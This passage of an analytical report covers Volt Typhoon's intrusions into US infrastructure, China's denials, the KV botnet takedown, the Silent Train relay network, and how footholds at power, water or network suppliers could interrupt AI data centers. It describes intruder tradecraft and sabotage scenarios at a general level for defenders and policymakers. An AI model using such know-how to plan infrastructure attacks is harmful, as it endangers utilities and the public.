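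CVERC's own description of Dark Power fits the American break-ins badly. ThreatMon first saw the gang attacking in January 2023, years after Volt Typhoon's earliest known break-ins. Its victims were in countries as far apart as Algeria, Peru and the Czech Republic, with no pattern of country or industry. The gang locked files and left ransom notes, but Littleton's intruders stayed for more than 300 days, and the utility has not reported any demand for money.

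ThreatMon objected to how CVERC used its work. CVERC had noticed that the list of addresses was hidden under a picture on the back cover of ThreatMon's report. In July it claimed, citing an anonymous insider, that an American intelligence agency had pressured ThreatMon to withdraw the report. ThreatMon replied that CVERC had completely mischaracterised the company's changes, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*.

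By July the Chinese account had also expanded. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) quotes the second report as calling Volt Typhoon a "misinformation campaign" that American intelligence agencies had planned, though CVERC still blamed Dark Power for the intrusions. In October CVERC (2024) called the affair "a political farce written, directed and acted by the U.S. federal government". It cited an American toolkit for disguising where attacks come from, and accused the United States of having "pre-positioned" itself in other countries' products.

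The toolkit would show that American agencies could fake a Chinese operation, but CVERC needed evidence that they had faked this one. The charge about American pre-positioning may be true, but it does not support the denial, since both countries could be doing it. China's state broadcaster CGTN (2024) added that more than 50 experts from several countries agreed that the United States had no concrete evidence, but those experts could not have seen evidence that the agencies kept secret.

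CVERC's allegation of a financial motive deserves more attention. The hearing took place days before the president's deadline for sending a budget to Congress, and Wray used it to argue against cutting the FBI's resources. CVERC pointed out that Microsoft and Lumen, which had both published research on the group, held large Pentagon contracts. Officials and companies with something to gain may well describe a threat in the most alarming terms, which is a reason to rely more on the details in the advisory than on the language of the hearing.

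The proposed increase in CISA's budget is a poor reason to think that the break-ins never happened. By CVERC's own figures, the increase was $103 million in a budget of about $3 billion, or less than 4%. A conspiracy to get that money would have had to include the managers of a small Massachusetts utility, who rebuilt their network, and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which receive none of it.

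*China's Influence Ops*, from SentinelOne (where Cary works), concludes that CVERC's third report was trying to stir up the American debate about Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, and to encourage Chinese government offices to give up foreign technology. Those motives don't make CVERC's denial false, just as the FBI's interest in its budget doesn't make the FBI's claims false. The denial fails because its evidence doesn't support it. It also offers no innocent purpose for the intrusions, because it denies that China carried them out.

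### Slowing an army, frightening the public, or deterring Washington

Officials used the word "disruption" for three different aims, each of which would lead China to use its footholds at a different time and against different targets.

The narrowest aim is to slow an American military deployment. Harry Coker, then the White House's national cyber director, told the committee that the group wanted to disrupt the military's ability to mobilise early in a conflict. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike argued, in an interview quoted by Cyber Daily, that China wants to be able to hold up an aircraft carrier group in a war over Taiwan "without a shot being fired". A deployment depends on ports, fuel, supplies and communications, so Microsoft's 2023 judgement about links between the United States and Asia also fits this aim. The aim explains the targeting of Guam and the ports well,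 but it hardly explains the targeting of Littleton.

Easterly put more weight on frightening the public. She recalled the criminal attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, which stopped fuel deliveries to the east coast for several days and caused some panic. She asked the committee to imagine many pipelines failing at once, with telephones down, polluted water and derailed trains, and said China's government believed this would probably crush Americans' will to defend Taiwan. Small water and power utilities across the country would make sense as targets if that were the aim. But Chinese planners would have to weigh the risk that Americans who lost their water to a foreign attack might become more willing to fight.

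If the footholds were meant as a deterrent, they would work before any war began, and China would gain most if it never had to use them. Gallagher suggested to Easterly that China might want either to hold the United States hostage, so that it would be afraid to respond to a crisis, or to cause casualties in the country. She answered "absolutely". Cary similarly read the Geneva remarks as a signal that China had the capability and was willing to use it.

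Deterrence does not easily explain why the group hid for years, because a threat cannot deter a government that does not know about it. If China had revealed a foothold, the owner would have closed it. Until May 2023 the group behaved as if it wanted to keep its access for use. The American disclosures then gave China a chance to deter as well, because US officials now believed there were more footholds than they had found. In Geneva, Wang could hint at a capability without naming any network. The aim may therefore have changed after the group was caught, or Chinese officials may have wanted all three effects from the start.

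### What the footholds have not been used for

At the January 2024 hearing, Krishnamoorthi remarked to Nakasone that China had not yet activated its access, and Nakasone did not dispute it. Nobody has publicly reported since then that the group used a foothold to stop a service or damage equipment. This is weak evidence for either side, though people sometimes take it as a sign that officials exaggerated. China and the United States have not fought a war over Taiwan or come close to one in those years, so an intruder saving its access for such a war would have done nothing with it yet, and a spy would not have broken anything either.

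The public record also does not establish how far the preparation had gone, because the published evidence comes from victims' networks. That evidence can show where the intruders went and which files they opened, but not what orders they had, who gave them, or whether anyone in Beijing had drawn up a list of services to cut off. It also does not show whether an attempt at disruption would have succeeded.

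## Can footholds be found and removed?

Defenders can find and remove footholds, as the utility in Littleton did, but they can rarely be sure that a network has none. Governments and telecommunications companies can also attack the relay networks that intruders use to reach their victims. Volt Typhoon lost the main part of one relay network in December 2023, but it had already begun building another.

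### What a search can miss

Investigators usually look for intruders by checking for unfamiliar programs, odd log-ins and connections to suspicious addresses. Volt Typhoon's methods leave few of these signs, and the log-in records that might reveal the group are often incomplete.

Intrusions on edge devices are especially easy to miss because most firewalls and routers cannot run the security software that companies install on office computers. In 2023 Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research arm, called the network edge a "soft spot" in many companies' defences and said remote working had made the problem worse. The victim has even less chance of examining the relay from which the intruder connects, since it may be a router in a stranger's house. Lumen (2023) thought the group deliberately chose devices that security teams could not reach.

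More recently the group has broken into management software, which lets an organisation control many computers or network devices from one place. An intruder there does not need to move from server to server collecting passwords, as the group did at the water organisation CISA described. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* reports that the intruders used the software's own features to control machines and transfer files, and in several cases then erased or altered the records.

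Investigators found malicious code in some of these systems, but it ran only in memory, so restarting the machine would usually have removed it. Cisco's researchers separately described custom malware on network controllers, planted by a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Volt Typhoon's. Volt Typhoon's reputation for avoiding malware may be out of date for break-ins of this kind.

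A foothold may also lie outside the utility's own network. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the group targeted companies that manage other organisations' computers, presumably to reach their customers. A utility could search every machine it owns and see only its contractor's usual account doing what looks like routine work.

The intruder also doesn't have to be in the network when defenders search it. According to Zetter, the hackers often stayed inside a network for only a few hours or minutes, then erased their tracks. They also took passwords that would let them return. Between visits, this kind of foothold is a stolen password that still works, with nothing running on the victim's network for defenders to find.

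### What a clean search is worth

A clean search result may prove little. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 utilities have a foothold on their networks, and that a search of all 1,000 finds half of the footholds. The searchers will tell the other 950 utilities that they found nothing, though 50 of those still have a foothold. A clean result therefore lowers a utility's chance of having a foothold from 10% to about 5%. If the search finds only one foothold in five, the chance falls only to about 8%.

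The real success rate is hard to measure because investigators learn they missed a foothold only if someone finds it later. A second search helps most when it uses different evidence. If a second, independent method also found half of the remaining footholds, the chance would fall to about 3%, but searching the same incomplete log-in records again would probably miss the same intruders. Sensors that record new traffic can help because the group has to return to renew its passwords.

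An organisation can also remove a foothold without finding it. A new password locks out anyone who stole the old one, even if nobody noticed the theft, so a cautious utility could follow CISA's advice to Volt Typhoon's victims and reset every password even after a search finds nothing. The reset works only if the utility also closes the way in, because otherwise the group can return and steal the new passwords. Rebuilding the whole network, as Littleton did, takes money and skilled staff that many utilities lack.

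### The KV botnet

On 13 December 2023 Lumen announced that its researchers at Black Lotus Labs had found a botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control, carrying traffic for Volt Typhoon and other Chinese state groups. The KV botnet, as they named it, had been active since at least February 2022. Lumen carries internet traffic between other companies' networks, so the researchers could see the hijacked routers contacting the servers that controlled them.

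The botnet had several parts, including the KV cluster, which relayed the operators' traffic during break-ins at selected targets, and the JDY cluster, which scanned the internet for possible targets. Lumen began discarding all traffic crossing its network to the control servers, which made it harder for the operators to reach the routers.

The FBI obtained its first warrant for an operation against the infected routers on 6 December 2023. Black Lotus Labs' follow-up report, *KV-botnet*, estimates that the FBI began sending the routers commands to delete the malware and block reinfection between 6 and 8 December. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024.

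The operators quickly tried to get their routers back. They worked for eight hours straight on 8 December and for nearly ten hours the next day. Over four days they contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. They had previously infected just over 100 devices in an average month. In early January, Lumen blocked a set of backup servers that the operators had started using around 5 December. By the end of January, Black Lotus Labs had seen no new control servers and judged that the KV cluster was inert.

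The FBI and Lumen had stopped a working relay network, and the operators' efforts to save it suggest that they valued it. But the operation had no effect on the footholds in victims' networks. If the group had stolen a water company administrator's password through the KV botnet, the password would still have worked after the FBI cleaned the routers, and the group would have needed only another route to the company's log-in page.

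### The part that survived

The FBI's operation seems to have focused on the KV cluster. The JDY cluster went silent for about 15 days, probably because the operators were trying to rebuild KV, and then returned with about 650 devices, down from about 1,500. Black Lotus Labs noted in early 2024 that JDY was still running.

By June 2026 the JDY botnet had recovered to more than 1,500 devices, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. The Next Web reports that these are home and small-office routers, firewalls and other connected equipment, mostly in the United States and Brazil. In *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*, Paganini (2026) highlights American military networks among the systems the botnet maps.

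JDY scans and catalogues machines that are open to the internet, and state hackers can use the results to choose where to break in. It now starts looking for vulnerable machines within hours of a flaw being announced. A small utility may take weeks to install the fix, so the hackers could know about its unprotected firewall well before its staff patch it.

### Silent Train

On 28 October 2026 Black Lotus Labs disclosed the relay system that Volt Typhoon had used after the KV botnet, and called it "Silent Train". Volt Typhoon started building it around November 2023, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*. That was shortly before the FBI acted against KV, so the FBI operation did not prompt the new system, though the group used it much more once KV was gone.

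The operators kept lasting control of the KV botnet's routers, but they assembled a new Silent Train chain for each session. Traffic went from a rented server outside the United States through hijacked devices abroad, then exited through at least one hijacked device in the United States. Sometimes six steps separated the operator from the victim. When the session ended, the operators deleted their files and keys from the relays and abandoned the chain.

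Some types of device always did the same job. For example, modems made by the Brazilian company Intelbras worked only as relays abroad, while Netgear home routers and Fortinet firewalls served as the American exit points. Clubic reports that from early 2025 the operators kept some business equipment for one to three months, so the chains were a little less disposable than the description of a fresh route for every visit suggests.

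Black Lotus Labs found Silent Train by studying traffic on Lumen's network over about three years. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the work often felt like "a wild goose chase" (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*). His team followed individual connections until it found a pattern that recurred across sessions even though the devices changed. The researchers could then recognise new sessions, see which organisations the traffic reached and warn them. Separate examinations with partners showed what the intruders had done to some of the victims.

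Horka gave the main measurements to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*:

- The group could build a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes.
- A session lasted about four hours on average.
- The group had used more than 27 classes of device.

As Horka warned, this was not a complete census. The method can miss sessions that do not cross Lumen's network or do not match the pattern, so the real number of victims is probably higher than the hundreds that Lumen notified. But the number of notifications does not show how many footholds there were, because it includes both organisations where the intruders reached the operational technology (OT) and those where they copied some files and left. Lumen also sells security services and has not published a list of victims that others could check.

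The group chose its targets carefully, typically going after one to five organisations in a session and often only one. The most frequent locations were Hawaii, California and Texas, which all have large military bases and the communications and transport networks that support American forces in the Pacific. Black Lotus Labs took this as support for the pre-positioning explanation. But Horka told Zetter that the intruders had taken documents about military operations, and that he thought the group was both pre-positioning and spying: "I don't think they are just trying to preposition or espionage".

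Police cannot easily repeat the KV operation against Silent Train. Horka said there "isn't one network to take down", since the devices in use today will be different tomorrow. He hopes that publishing the group's methods will make it harder for the group to hide. But the group may respond by changing the pattern that the researchers had learned to recognise, and Lumen would then lose track of it for a time.

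### What defenders can do about the relays

Other groups also hide this way. NCSC and its partners wrote their April 2026 advisory on covert networks because Chinese groups in general had changed their methods, and New Zealand's NCSC wrote that most China-linked groups are believed to use such networks. Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the agencies' explanation that the networks are a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect.

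NCSC warned that static defences alone may not keep intruders out. The most common static defence is a list of internet addresses to block. Such a list was useful against the KV botnet, whose routers stayed in use for some time, but is nearly useless against a group that can assemble a new chain of relays in two minutes. Blocking foreign addresses does not help either, because the last relay is in the United States.

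The agencies advise every organisation to map its edge devices and record their normal traffic, especially through the virtual private network. At a utility where a dozen people work from home, someone could learn which internet providers they use and when they connect. A log-in from an unfamiliar home router would then stand out, even if the router was nearby. The method produces false alarms when employees travel or change providers. It is also weaker against Volt Typhoon than against a careless intruder, because the group studies how a victim's staff behave before it breaks in.

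Lumen's researchers also recommended taking administrators' log-in pages off the open internet, installing updates quickly and keeping log-in records for longer, according to The Vanguard USA. These more basic steps seem better suited to defending against Volt Typhoon than Lumen's 2023 advice to watch for large data transfers, since the group often takes only a few documents. However, updates cannot stop an intruder who uses a zero-day, and Black Lotus Labs confirmed that the group had exploited at least four through Silent Train.

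### Do footholds remain?

In 2026, Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting under secretary of energy, said he was concerned about the likelihood that hackers had already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting "to hold it at risk for a time and place of their choosing". *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) also reports him saying that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid. Fitzsimmons was describing a likelihood, and he did not say how many networks might be affected or give evidence from any particular one.

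Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, went further and called major infrastructure disruptions inevitable. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, connects this with a shift in government strategy from preventing break-ins to keeping services going when they happen. That strategy makes sense if officials doubt they can find every foothold, but it also makes sense as a precaution against criminals and storms, so it is only indirect evidence that footholds remain.

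DiMolfetta reported the most specific recent claims, which come from anonymous sources and concern Energy Department facilities and utilities over the past year. Nobody has publicly confirmed them. They are also easy to confuse with the work of another Chinese group, QTFY, which broke into three of the department's national laboratories in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*.

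Footholds probably remain, whether or not the anonymous claims are true. The group was still active in 2026, it had stolen passwords from many organisations, and nobody has reported that all of its victims have searched their networks and changed those passwords. The public does not know how many footholds remain or how many are within reach of equipment, and the government may not know either.

### Who has to look?

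A US organisation's duty to look for intruders depends on what it runs. Companies that operate the high-voltage bulk electric system must meet security standards. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They generally do not cover the local lines that carry electricity to homes and most businesses. States oversee many of the companies that own those lines, while towns and cooperatives often run their own.

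Krejsa writes in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* that only 10–20% of the electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. He cites a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, but does not say whether the share refers to companies, power lines or electricity. The figure is therefore rough, but it suggests that most of the system falls outside the federal rules, as Littleton's utility did.

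Even organisations that the standards cover have not always had to search for intruders already inside their networks. For years the rules focused on controlling access at the boundary of important networks, which does little against an intruder with a valid account. In 2025 the Commission approved a standard that will require operators to monitor traffic within the more important networks, but it gave them several years to comply.

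Water companies have weaker obligations. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computer systems, but the assessment need not include a search for intruders. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to have states inspect water companies' cybersecurity, but it withdrew the plan the same year after several states and industry groups challenged it in court.

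Small utilities would struggle to search thoroughly even if the law required it. Fitzsimmons was particularly worried about grids that serve military bases and belong to small towns, "where you have one person working on IT". That person may also look after the billing system. To search for intruders, they would have to learn what normal administrative work looks like, keep months of records and notice one odd log-in among thousands. The Energy Department shares intelligence with utilities and helps them test equipment for weaknesses. Littleton had sensors from a programme of that kind but still needed the FBI's warning.

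The US government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, set in 2013 and kept in 2024, includes energy, water, communications and information technology, but has no separate sector for AI data centers. A company that runs data centers may count as part of the information technology sector, but no agency is specifically responsible for protecting the sites together with the suppliers they depend on. A separate designation would give one agency that job and could make it easier to share warnings. It would not by itself require anyone to search a network, since most existing sectors rely largely on voluntary cooperation.

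The protection around a data center therefore depends on who supplies its power and water. A very large site may connect directly to high-voltage lines, whose operators have to meet the federal standards, while a smaller one may buy power from a town utility that doesn't have to. Both may depend on a local water company with few obligations of either kind.

The operator can make up for some of this by contract. It could refuse to buy from a utility that does not keep log-in records for a year, or pay for sensors on the utility's network and require the utility to report any intruder. Krejsa recommends that the largest cloud companies use their purchasing power to improve security among energy suppliers, because those companies know a great deal about both electricity and Chinese hacking. But a contract binds only the supplier that signs it. The supplier's contractors, and the neighbouring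 utilities whose networks connect to it, would still decide for themselves whether to look for intruders.

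## How could a foothold in power, water or network systems affect an AI data center?

An intruder with a foothold at a power, water or network supplier could probably interrupt an AI data center for hours, at a cost its owner could easily afford. To keep the site shut for months, the intruder would usually have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, and hackers have rarely managed that.

AI data centers vary greatly in size. PJM (2026), which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., proposes to treat computing sites of 50 megawatts (MW) or more as a separate class of customer. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 150 MW if each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that a campus approved in Utah in 2026 will need 9,000 MW, more than twice what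 the whole state typically uses.

All of these sites depend on much the same chain of systems, several of which belong to other organisations.

| | Who usually runs it | What its loss would do | What can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | A transmission company, under a regional grid operator | Often nothing, if only one line fails | Other lines |
| Substation | The utility or the data center operator | Cuts the site off from the grid | A second substation or transformer, then the site's own backup |
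| On-site generation and batteries | The data center operator or an energy contractor | Stops the site if they are its main supply; otherwise removes its protection | The grid, or spare units |
| Cooling and water | The operator runs the cooling; a water utility often supplies it | Forces the chips to slow down or shut off | Spare pumps, storage tanks, another water source |
| Fibre links | Telecommunications companies | Cuts off users and other sites | Cables on separate routes |
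| Building controls | The operator and its contractors | Can disrupt power, cooling, fire suppression or doors from inside | Manual operation and separate safety cut-outs |

### Power

The grid can usually lose one line without cutting anyone off. In *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience*, Abdu Jyothi (2023) explains that American and European operators follow an "N-1" rule, which requires the system to keep working after any single component fails. Protecting the grid against several failures at once costs much more, and operators rarely do it.

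If a data center has only one substation to lower the voltage of its power supply, an intruder who opened the substation's breakers could cut the whole site off from the grid. Unless the equipment was damaged, staff could close the breakers again once they regained remote control or reached the substation.

Most data centers can keep running in the meantime, and the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) describes how. An uninterruptible power supply switches the computers to batteries as soon as the voltage drops, and the batteries only need to last through a brief disturbance or until the backup generators start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

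Once a data center switches to backup generators, it can run for as long as its fuel lasts. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and operators can extend this with deliveries. A six-hour blackout should therefore make little difference to a site with full backup, provided the generators start.

Other sites generate their own electricity continuously. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) reports that since December 2025 the Irish grid operator has required data centers above a certain size to provide generation on site or nearby. An on-site plant makes a site less dependent on distant power lines, but the plant has its own operational technology (OT). If it burns gas, the site also depends on a pipeline company.

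### Why training sites may have less backup

An ordinary cloud data center serves many customers who need it all the time, such as shops taking orders. A site that only trains models may be running one large job for its owner, and engineers can resume that job from the last checkpoint after an outage. Generators and batteries for 150 MW are expensive, so the owner may reasonably accept occasional interruptions instead.

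Microsoft made such a choice at its new Atlanta site, saying in November 2025 that the AI chips there would not have on-site generation or uninterruptible power supplies because the local grid was reliable enough. The statement covered only the chips, so the storage holding the checkpoints may still have backup power. Few operators publish these arrangements, and Microsoft's decision may not be typical.

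The decision to give up generators also relies on the grid's past record, which mostly reflects storms, worn parts and human mistakes. A grid that has rarely failed for these reasons could still be vulnerable to an intruder who chooses when to disrupt it. The operator is therefore also trusting the utility's cybersecurity, perhaps without having examined it.

The case for limited backup is weaker at sites that run trained models for users, who would notice an outage immediately. The provider could send their requests to another site, but only if that site had spare chips. Krejsa expects AI computing to shift from remote training centers towards smaller sites nearer to users.

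### Cooling and water

Backup power helps only if the cooling keeps working. NERC notes that cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage changes, so one disturbance can affect both the computers and their cooling. Servers normally slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so an intruder who stopped the cooling, as CISA warned could happen in server rooms, would be more likely to interrupt operations than to ruin the chips.

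Damage is still possible if the protection fails. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting AI infrastructure, warns that a cooling failure can destroy hardware. It describes no case in which hackers caused this.

Losing water is a greater risk at sites that cool by evaporation. The American Security Project estimates that a medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons a year for cooling, or roughly 300,000 a day, and that larger sites use up to 5 million a day. Storing one day's supply for a large site could take tanks holding as much as seven or eight Olympic swimming pools. Recirculating systems avoid most of this problem.

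Most of the water systems that serve the main data center clusters belong to towns or rural cooperatives with few IT staff. In November 2023, a group working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into controllers at a similar utility, the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to operate the system by hand.

In July 2026, hackers attacked dozens of water facilities across 12 states. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* reports that the attacks caused flooding and lower water pressure in some places, and that some authorities told residents to boil their water. US government sources blamed Iran. Lower pressure could force a data center that relies on the public water supply to reduce its computing within hours, depending on how much water it has stored.

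### Fibre links and building controls

If a data center lost its fibre links, a training run within one building could continue for a while, because the chips exchange data over the building's own network. A run spread across several sites might have to stop or continue with fewer chips. A site serving users would become unreachable once its last link failed, though its machines would still work.

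Operators normally buy links from more than one company, but those companies may run cables along the same route or draw power from the same grid. Abdu Jyothi examined shared grids at Amazon's cloud business, which divides its data centers into "availability zones" intended to fail separately. After accounting for the grids supplying them, she found that only 19 of 87 zones were still independent.

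That figure describes an extreme case. Abdu Jyothi treated each synchronised grid as a single failure zone, and one such grid covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. An intruder at a single utility would be very unlikely to bring all of it down. The result matters more to a company whose main site and spare capacity are in neighbouring counties, because a much smaller blackout could stop both.

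Backup generators protect a data center when a power line fails, but they may not help if an intruder in the building controls interferes with the switches between the generators and the computers. The American Security Project says that cooling controllers, power distribution units and building management systems come from a small group of suppliers. A foothold at a maintenance contractor could therefore give an intruder access to several sites, including sites owned by rival AI companies. Staff can operate some of this equipment by hand, though probably not quickly across a whole campus.

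### The cost of an interruption

Suppose an intruder cuts the power to a site with 100,000 chips during a training run, and the chips have no backup. The outage lasts six hours. Engineers then need two hours to restart the run, and the chips have to repeat the half hour of work they had done since the last checkpoint. Each chip loses 8.5 hours. If an hour of one chip's time is worth $2.50, the loss is:

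100,000 chips × 8.5 hours × $2.50 = $2.125 million

The owner loses about $2.1 million and the model arrives 8.5 hours late, a delay of about 0.4% on a 90-day run.

The loss rises in proportion to the assumed price per hour. Even if the power returns at once, the lost work and the restart cost $625,000. Four momentary interruptions would therefore cost $2.5 million, more than the single six-hour outage. A few minutes of battery power would prevent all four, so batteries may be worth buying even at a site that doesn't need generators.

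The calculation leaves out harm to customers, which would often be the main cost of an outage at an ordinary data center. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an average cost of $8,851 per minute of unplanned downtime. At that rate a six-hour outage costs about $3.2 million, even though the average data center is presumably much smaller than one with 100,000 AI chips. An AI company that sold access to its models from the same site would face both kinds of loss.

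### When the equipment is destroyed

Destroying the site's large transformer would be far more serious. If the site had no spare and no other supply, it might have to wait a year or more for a replacement. At the same price, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year would cost about $2.2 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as the six-hour outage. The actual loss would probably be lower, because the owner would look for a spare transformer, bring in generators or move the chips elsewhere.

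Replacement grid connections are harder to find while so many data centers are being built. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average waiting times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. They also report that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work to supply it can take five to ten years. An operator that lost its connection could not expect to replace it elsewhere in a few months.

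Computer commands can destroy heavy equipment. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a generator with a simulated cyberattack that made it run out of step with the grid. Stuxnet later damaged centrifuges in a working plant. But in both cases the people responsible knew a great deal about the machine, and the laboratory had its own generator to experiment on.

Utilities also install protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. An intruder could interrupt power by opening a breaker, but would usually also have to defeat a transformer's protection to destroy it. Volt Typhoon's collection of relay manuals at one victim is therefore more worrying than its access to ordinary office files, though a manual alone would not let the group defeat that protection.

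### Trouble that starts at the data center

A data center's own protection can cause trouble for its neighbours. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection worked as intended. But the data centers' own protection took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid, as much as ten of the 100,000-chip sites described above would use.

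All of this demand came from data centers. NERC found that the sites had switched themselves to backup power; the utility had not disconnected any of them. Many had controls that counted disturbances and typically switched the site to backup power after three in a minute. The site then stayed on backup until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third disturbance and stayed off for hours.

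Power supply then exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to remove equipment that was supporting the voltage. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, and the frequency returned to normal in about four minutes. But engineers had designed the grid mainly to survive the sudden loss of a power station, and had not planned for so many large customers disconnecting at once.

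It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that nearly 3,000 MW of data centers disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused a second group to disconnect. The total was about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's system. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

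Hackers did not cause either event, but the data centers' controls respond to a change in voltage whatever its cause, so a disturbance an intruder created at a utility could have the same effect. The American Security Project also warns that hackers inside a data center could change its workload to suddenly raise or lower its demand by more than 100 MW, which it says could set off wider failures. PJM's experience suggests that a large grid could manage a change of that size at one site, but it might matter more on a small local network.

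Regulators are trying to make the sites stay connected through brief disturbances. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing sites, but PJM does not expect the requirements on staying connected until 2027. In November 2026 PJM proposed its own rules, which would give existing sites a year to comply.

Engineers' uncertainty about how data centers would respond to a grid disturbance is a large part of the problem. SAN reports that NERC examined about 33,000 MW of operating data centers in 2026 and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave. An intruder would know no more than the engineers, so an attempt to interrupt one site for an hour might disconnect many others, or the site might switch to its generators and keep running.

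### What sabotage has achieved

Ukraine provides the clearest cases of hackers using footholds to cut off electricity. In December 2015, Russian hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks opened breakers at about 30 substations. They got in through deceptive emails, then moved from the IT network to the operational technology (OT) network, which the companies had not properly separated from it (Aljohani 2022, *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures*). They also wiped computers and interfered with the equipment operators used to communicate with the substations.

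Almost a quarter of a million people lost power. Aljohani says the outage lasted nearly six hours, while TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage* says a couple of hours. Power probably returned to some areas sooner than others. Workers restored it by closing the breakers by hand at the substations.

A year later, hackers again used access they had gained beforehand to open every circuit breaker at a substation north of Kyiv. Large parts of the city briefly lost power. In 2022, during the invasion, Ukraine stopped another attempt that Aljohani says could have cut power to two million people.

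These outages were about as long as the one in the training example. A training site without backup power would have lost a few million dollars, and a site with working generators might have lost nothing. The attackers needed months of preparation, even though parts of Ukraine's grid dated from Soviet times and were familiar to Russian engineers.

The next major attack came on 29 December 2025, when hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. They struck during low temperatures and snowstorms. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, called the attacks purely destructive and compared them to arson. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the hackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant.

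Nobody lost electricity in the December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid. The security company ESET said it knew of no successful disruption, but Dragos found that the hackers had disabled some equipment beyond repair, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026). Both can be true if ESET meant disruption to customers. The hackers mainly damaged the devices that grid operators use to communicate with the wind and solar farms, which could keep generating. Dragos judged the operation rushed and opportunistic, and could not tell whether the hackers had also tried to control the generating equipment.

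Dragos and ESET linked the attack, with medium confidence, to Russian state hackers. Dragos describes one group that obtains access and keeps it quietly for long periods, and another that uses it when the time is right. If China worked in a similar way, Volt Typhoon's lack of known sabotage would be a poor guide to what another group might do with the passwords Volt Typhoon stole.

In July 2026, a small British power plant went offline for four days after a suspected Iranian attack. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) cites The Telegraph's unnamed sources for the length of the shutdown and the link to Iran. A British energy minister confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". The incident did not noticeably affect the national power supply, and officials have not published how the hackers got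 in or whether they had been in the plant's systems for long.

The British case is still a warning for data centers that generate their own power. The disruption lasted four days, much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts, and a plant too small to matter to the national grid could be the main supply for one site. In the training example, a four-day outage would cost about $25 million. That is small compared with the value of the chips, but the outage would set the run back by several days.

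### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that the modest results in Ukraine reflect a general problem. Hackers who sabotage equipment have to turn a system against its owner without the owner noticing in time. They want to act quickly, cause a large effect and control what happens, but improving any one of these usually makes at least one of the others worse.

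An intruder needs time to find weaknesses and learn how the system works, and one who hurries is more likely to make mistakes or be caught. A larger effect usually requires deeper access to more equipment, which takes longer and gives the owner more chances to notice. The intruder's control is never secure, because the owner can change the system or shut the intruder out, and the system may not respond as expected.

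Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. The blackouts took a long time to prepare and had brief effects. NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, had a much larger effect but escaped its makers' control. Aljohani reports that it infected 10% of Ukrainian computers, then spread around the world and caused losses of nearly $10 billion. The Polish attack came after Maschmeyer's article and fits his argument fairly well, because the hackers reached many sites in a hurry but did not cut off the power.

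His evidence comes largely from one country's operations against one neighbour, and governments may have been saving their best capabilities for a larger war. The argument also describes a tendency, which allows for exceptions. Stuxnet was precise and destructive, though it took its makers years to develop and eventually spread beyond its target.

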